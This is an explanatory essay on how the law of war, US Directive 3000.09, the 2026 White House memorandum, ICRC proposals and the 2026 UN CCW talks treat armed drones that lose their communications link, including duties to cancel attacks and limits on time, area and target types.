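Article 57 of the treaty requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible beforehand to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians low. "Feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances at the time. Once the attack is under way, they must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

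Suppose the drone in the earlier example loses its link on the way to the fuel truck at the barn, and headquarters then learns that the truck belongs to a relief agency. The duty to cancel clearly applies, because someone with authority over the attack now knows the facts. Headquarters has to try whatever might work, such as another radio, a relay through a second drone or a telephone call to the barn. The law doesn't require the impossible, so if every attempt fails, the legal question is mainly whether the decision to launch was reasonable.

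The duty is harder to apply when only the drone has the information, as when its camera records the agency's emblem on the truck's roof but no person can see the picture. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of governmental experts at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), includes the principle that the law of war places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. Somebody could therefore argue that nothing has "become apparent", because no person has seen the emblem.

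Under that argument, an army would benefit from knowing less, since a weapon with no link would never trigger the duty. A more sensible reading puts more weight on precautions before launch. If the attackers may lose the ability to cancel, they have to consider that when they choose the weapon, the place and the length of the flight.

Artillery is lawful even though crews can't recall a shell. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, near a point that somebody chose, but some drones can search for an hour. Jamming is also often foreseeable. Suppose a unit's drones lose their links in 60 of every 100 attacks, and the target turns out to be unlawful during the flight in 5 of every 100. If the two are independent, the unit should cancel but can't in about 3 of every 100 attacks. A commander who knows those figures can hardly call each case an accident. Whether the commander must use a shorter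 flight or a drone with better recognition software depends on what the unit has available.

### What the US directive allows

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets US policy for two classes of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

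The lost-link clause applies to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones. When communications degrade or fail, the weapon must not select and engage "individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised operator had not already selected. The Department of Defense left the clause unchanged in its 2017 administrative updates, and its fuller 2023 revision appears to have kept the substance.

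The clause would apply to the drone at the barn as follows.

| After the link fails, the drone | Does the clause allow it? |
|---|---|
| Attacks the fuel truck that the operator approved | Yes |
| Attacks any truck in a convoy that the operator selected | Yes, if the convoy is a specific enough group |
| Finds the truck gone and attacks a tank nearby | No |
| Mistakes a milk tanker for the fuel truck and attacks it | No, but preventing it depends on the recognition software |
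| Attacks the truck after the commander cancels the attack | Yes, because the operator had already selected it |

The clause limits which targets the drone may attack, but not how old the selection may be. It also doesn't require the drone to return home, hold position or destroy itself. How strictly it limits targets depends on the meaning of "specific target groups". Four trucks parked in one yard are clearly a specific group. "All enemy vehicles in this valley" would leave most of the choice to the software, yet the directive sets no maximum number of targets or area for a specific group.

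Some drones may fall outside the directive. It excludes unarmed platforms and munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided munitions. An FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way to the target over a fibre-optic cable arguably fits that exclusion. Adding terminal guidance would bring the drone under the directive, because software would then do some of the steering.

The 2012 text separately requires testing and training to ensure that a weapon completes its engagement within the time its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing. The 2023 revision extended this requirement to geographic area and other operational limits. These requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

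A weapon that has lost its link can't get further instructions from an operator, so it must end an engagement it can't complete within the intended time and area. Suppose the commander intended the attack on the fuel truck to finish within eight minutes and within a kilometre of the barn. If a headwind delays the drone until the ninth minute, it must break off, even though the lost-link clause would still allow the attack. But the directive relies on what people intended and sets no figure of its own. If the operator had eight minutes in mind but never entered a limit, the drone can't apply one.

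### Why autonomous weapons have different rules

The lost-link clause does not cover autonomous weapons. They are designed to choose targets without an operator, so losing contact does not by itself reduce the set of targets they may attack.

Instead, the directive's 2012 text requires the Pentagon's heads of policy and acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they must confirm that the design allows appropriate human judgement over the use of force and that the weapon can end an engagement that takes too long. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of these conditions for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

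The lost-link clause therefore separates two routes to approval rather than banning weapons that search for targets without a link. A company that wants its drone to look for new targets after losing contact can submit it for approval as an autonomous weapon.

One exception to the senior review covers human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapons don't select humans as targets. The supervisor can be on the spot, so a distant jammer is less likely to cut them off from the weapon. The 2023 revision extended this exception to systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Supervising those systems depends on a communications link, which the operator may lose just when the attack begins.

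### The 2026 memorandum and targeting doctrine

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum known as NSPM-11. It gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. Until a new text appears, nobody outside the government can tell whether the directive will keep its lost-link clause.

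The memorandum doesn't mention lost communications, but two of its general requirements are relevant. AI systems must be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. They must also be robust, which means they keep performing in varied circumstances, including ones they weren't intended to operate in. These requirements can conflict under jamming, because a drone that continues its attack after losing contact is robust, but nobody can monitor or correct it.

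The new text may also have to settle older arguments about definitions. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes widespread disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means and favours updating the Pentagon's definitions over replacing them.

The Pentagon had already changed a related document, its doctrine for choosing targets, in April 2026 without announcing the change. The doctrine isn't public, but Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and NDTV carries its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. According to the chapter, the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter also acknowledges serious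 moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. The official also referred only to AI, while Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy of every kind, including older automatic systems such as the Patriot battery that fired on a US Navy jet in 2003.

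A broken link prevents new attacks if a human must initiate each one, but if software initiates attacks and a human only monitors them, they can continue unsupervised. A policy that relied on monitoring would therefore need a separate rule for lost contact. The lost-link clause now provides such a rule for semi-autonomous weapons.

### Britain and China

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean live supervision or operating limits that people set in advance, but only the limits still work when the link fails. The US clause lets a weapon that loses contact attack only targets an operator has already selected. The British policy has no such restriction, so a British commander could in principle approve a search for a type of vehicle within a marked area. American forces could do the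 same only with a weapon approved as autonomous.

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon, one of which is that nobody can terminate it once it has started. A drone that loses its link has that feature until contact returns, unless it carries a timer or a similar device. But to meet China's definition, a weapon must also be lethal, operate without human control over any part of its task, have indiscriminate effects and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any weapon has all five features, so a ban based on this list would affect very few of the weapons that armies use now.

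### Should there be fixed limits?

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules that go beyond existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations against civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

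The other rule would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Under Additional Protocol I, an object can also become a military objective through its location, purpose or use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. The bus looks the same throughout, so a drone's camera may be unable to detect that it is protected again.

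This is a good argument for limiting the types of target a weapon can attack after it loses contact, because the limit removes many of the changes that only a message could reveal. It doesn't remove them all. For example, friendly troops may have captured the tank.

Limits on time and area reduce the chance that the situation will change before the weapon attacks. If 1% of valid approvals became invalid every minute, about 5% would be invalid after five minutes and 45% after an hour. A small area also lets a commander check who is there before launch. The 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS lists restrictions on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks as ways to control a weapon's effects.

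Time limits are the easiest to enforce on a weapon that has lost contact, because an onboard clock needs no signal. An area limit depends on reliable position data, which jamming can block, and a limit on target types depends on reliable recognition software.

Military objections to the target limits are substantial. A pickup truck full of ammunition or a farmhouse serving as a command post is a lawful target because of how it is being used, but the ICRC's second rule would bar autonomous weapons from attacking either. The ban on targeting people would rule out autonomous attacks on soldiers in a trench. Drones under human control could still make these attacks, but jamming might stop them, so an army that depends on drones might be unable to attack when it needs to. The effect of the ban on targeting people depends largely on whether a drone that steers itself towards a soldier whom an operator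 has marked counts as autonomous. US policy would treat it as semi-autonomous.

A single limit on time or area would also treat very different places alike. A five-minute search for a truck in a town may endanger far more civilians than an hour-long search for a warship over empty ocean. An opponent who learned a drone's time limit could also jam it until the limit passed. The 2025 draft avoids some of these problems by letting commanders set limits for each mission instead of specifying figures. That makes the limits easier for armies to accept, but a commander could satisfy the wording with a limit so loose that it protects few people.

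The United States has long argued that existing law is enough and that more autonomy can make attacks more accurate. The White House memorandum similarly argues that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. But a time limit is still useful on even a very accurate weapon, because its sensors can't detect that an order has been cancelled.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

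The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains.

One measure in the 2025 draft deals almost directly with lost contact. Under it, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a radio-operated off switch alone would satisfy the draft, even though it would be useless under jamming. A weapon would be safe to lose contact with only if it could stop without receiving an order, and the wording doesn't require that.

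The expert group adopted its final report in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms the need for human control and judgement and restricts weapons that can't comply with the law of war. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, also says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version dropped references to predictability and reliability, which the ICRC had called essential a few weeks earlier. The limit to military objectives by nature had disappeared from the draft by then.

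The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that work together and can identify, select and engage a target, and cause death, without an operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that this definition depends on what the system can do. It could therefore cover a drone like the Hornet, whose software can reportedly find and engage targets by itself, even when an operator makes the final choice. The same drone could count as semi-autonomous under US policy, where the classification depends on how the designers intend the weapon to work.

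EJIL: Talk! notes that in a network, one device may find a target, another confirm it and a third attack, and the devices may swap these jobs as circumstances change. Under the definition, a whole drone team might therefore count as one weapon system. If a partition splits the team, each half could be a different combination with different abilities, and a legal review of the complete team might not have covered either half.

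In November, the CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide whether to turn this work into treaty negotiations, as Brazil and six other countries had proposed. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying a Reuters report, about 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

At about two in the morning on the last night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia reportedly objected to both the negotiation and the limits. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold writes for a group that wants a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States, but the objections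 he reports from those final hours are Russia's.

The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The possibility of a binding agreement is "still open", as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, says in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but either Russia or the United States can block one within the CCW.

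Countries that want binding rules could negotiate them outside the CCW. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, according to the ICRC statement in Anews. Earlier campaigns moved talks on landmines and cluster munitions out of the CCW and produced treaties in 1997 and 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined those treaties, and a separate treaty on autonomous weapons might not bind them either.
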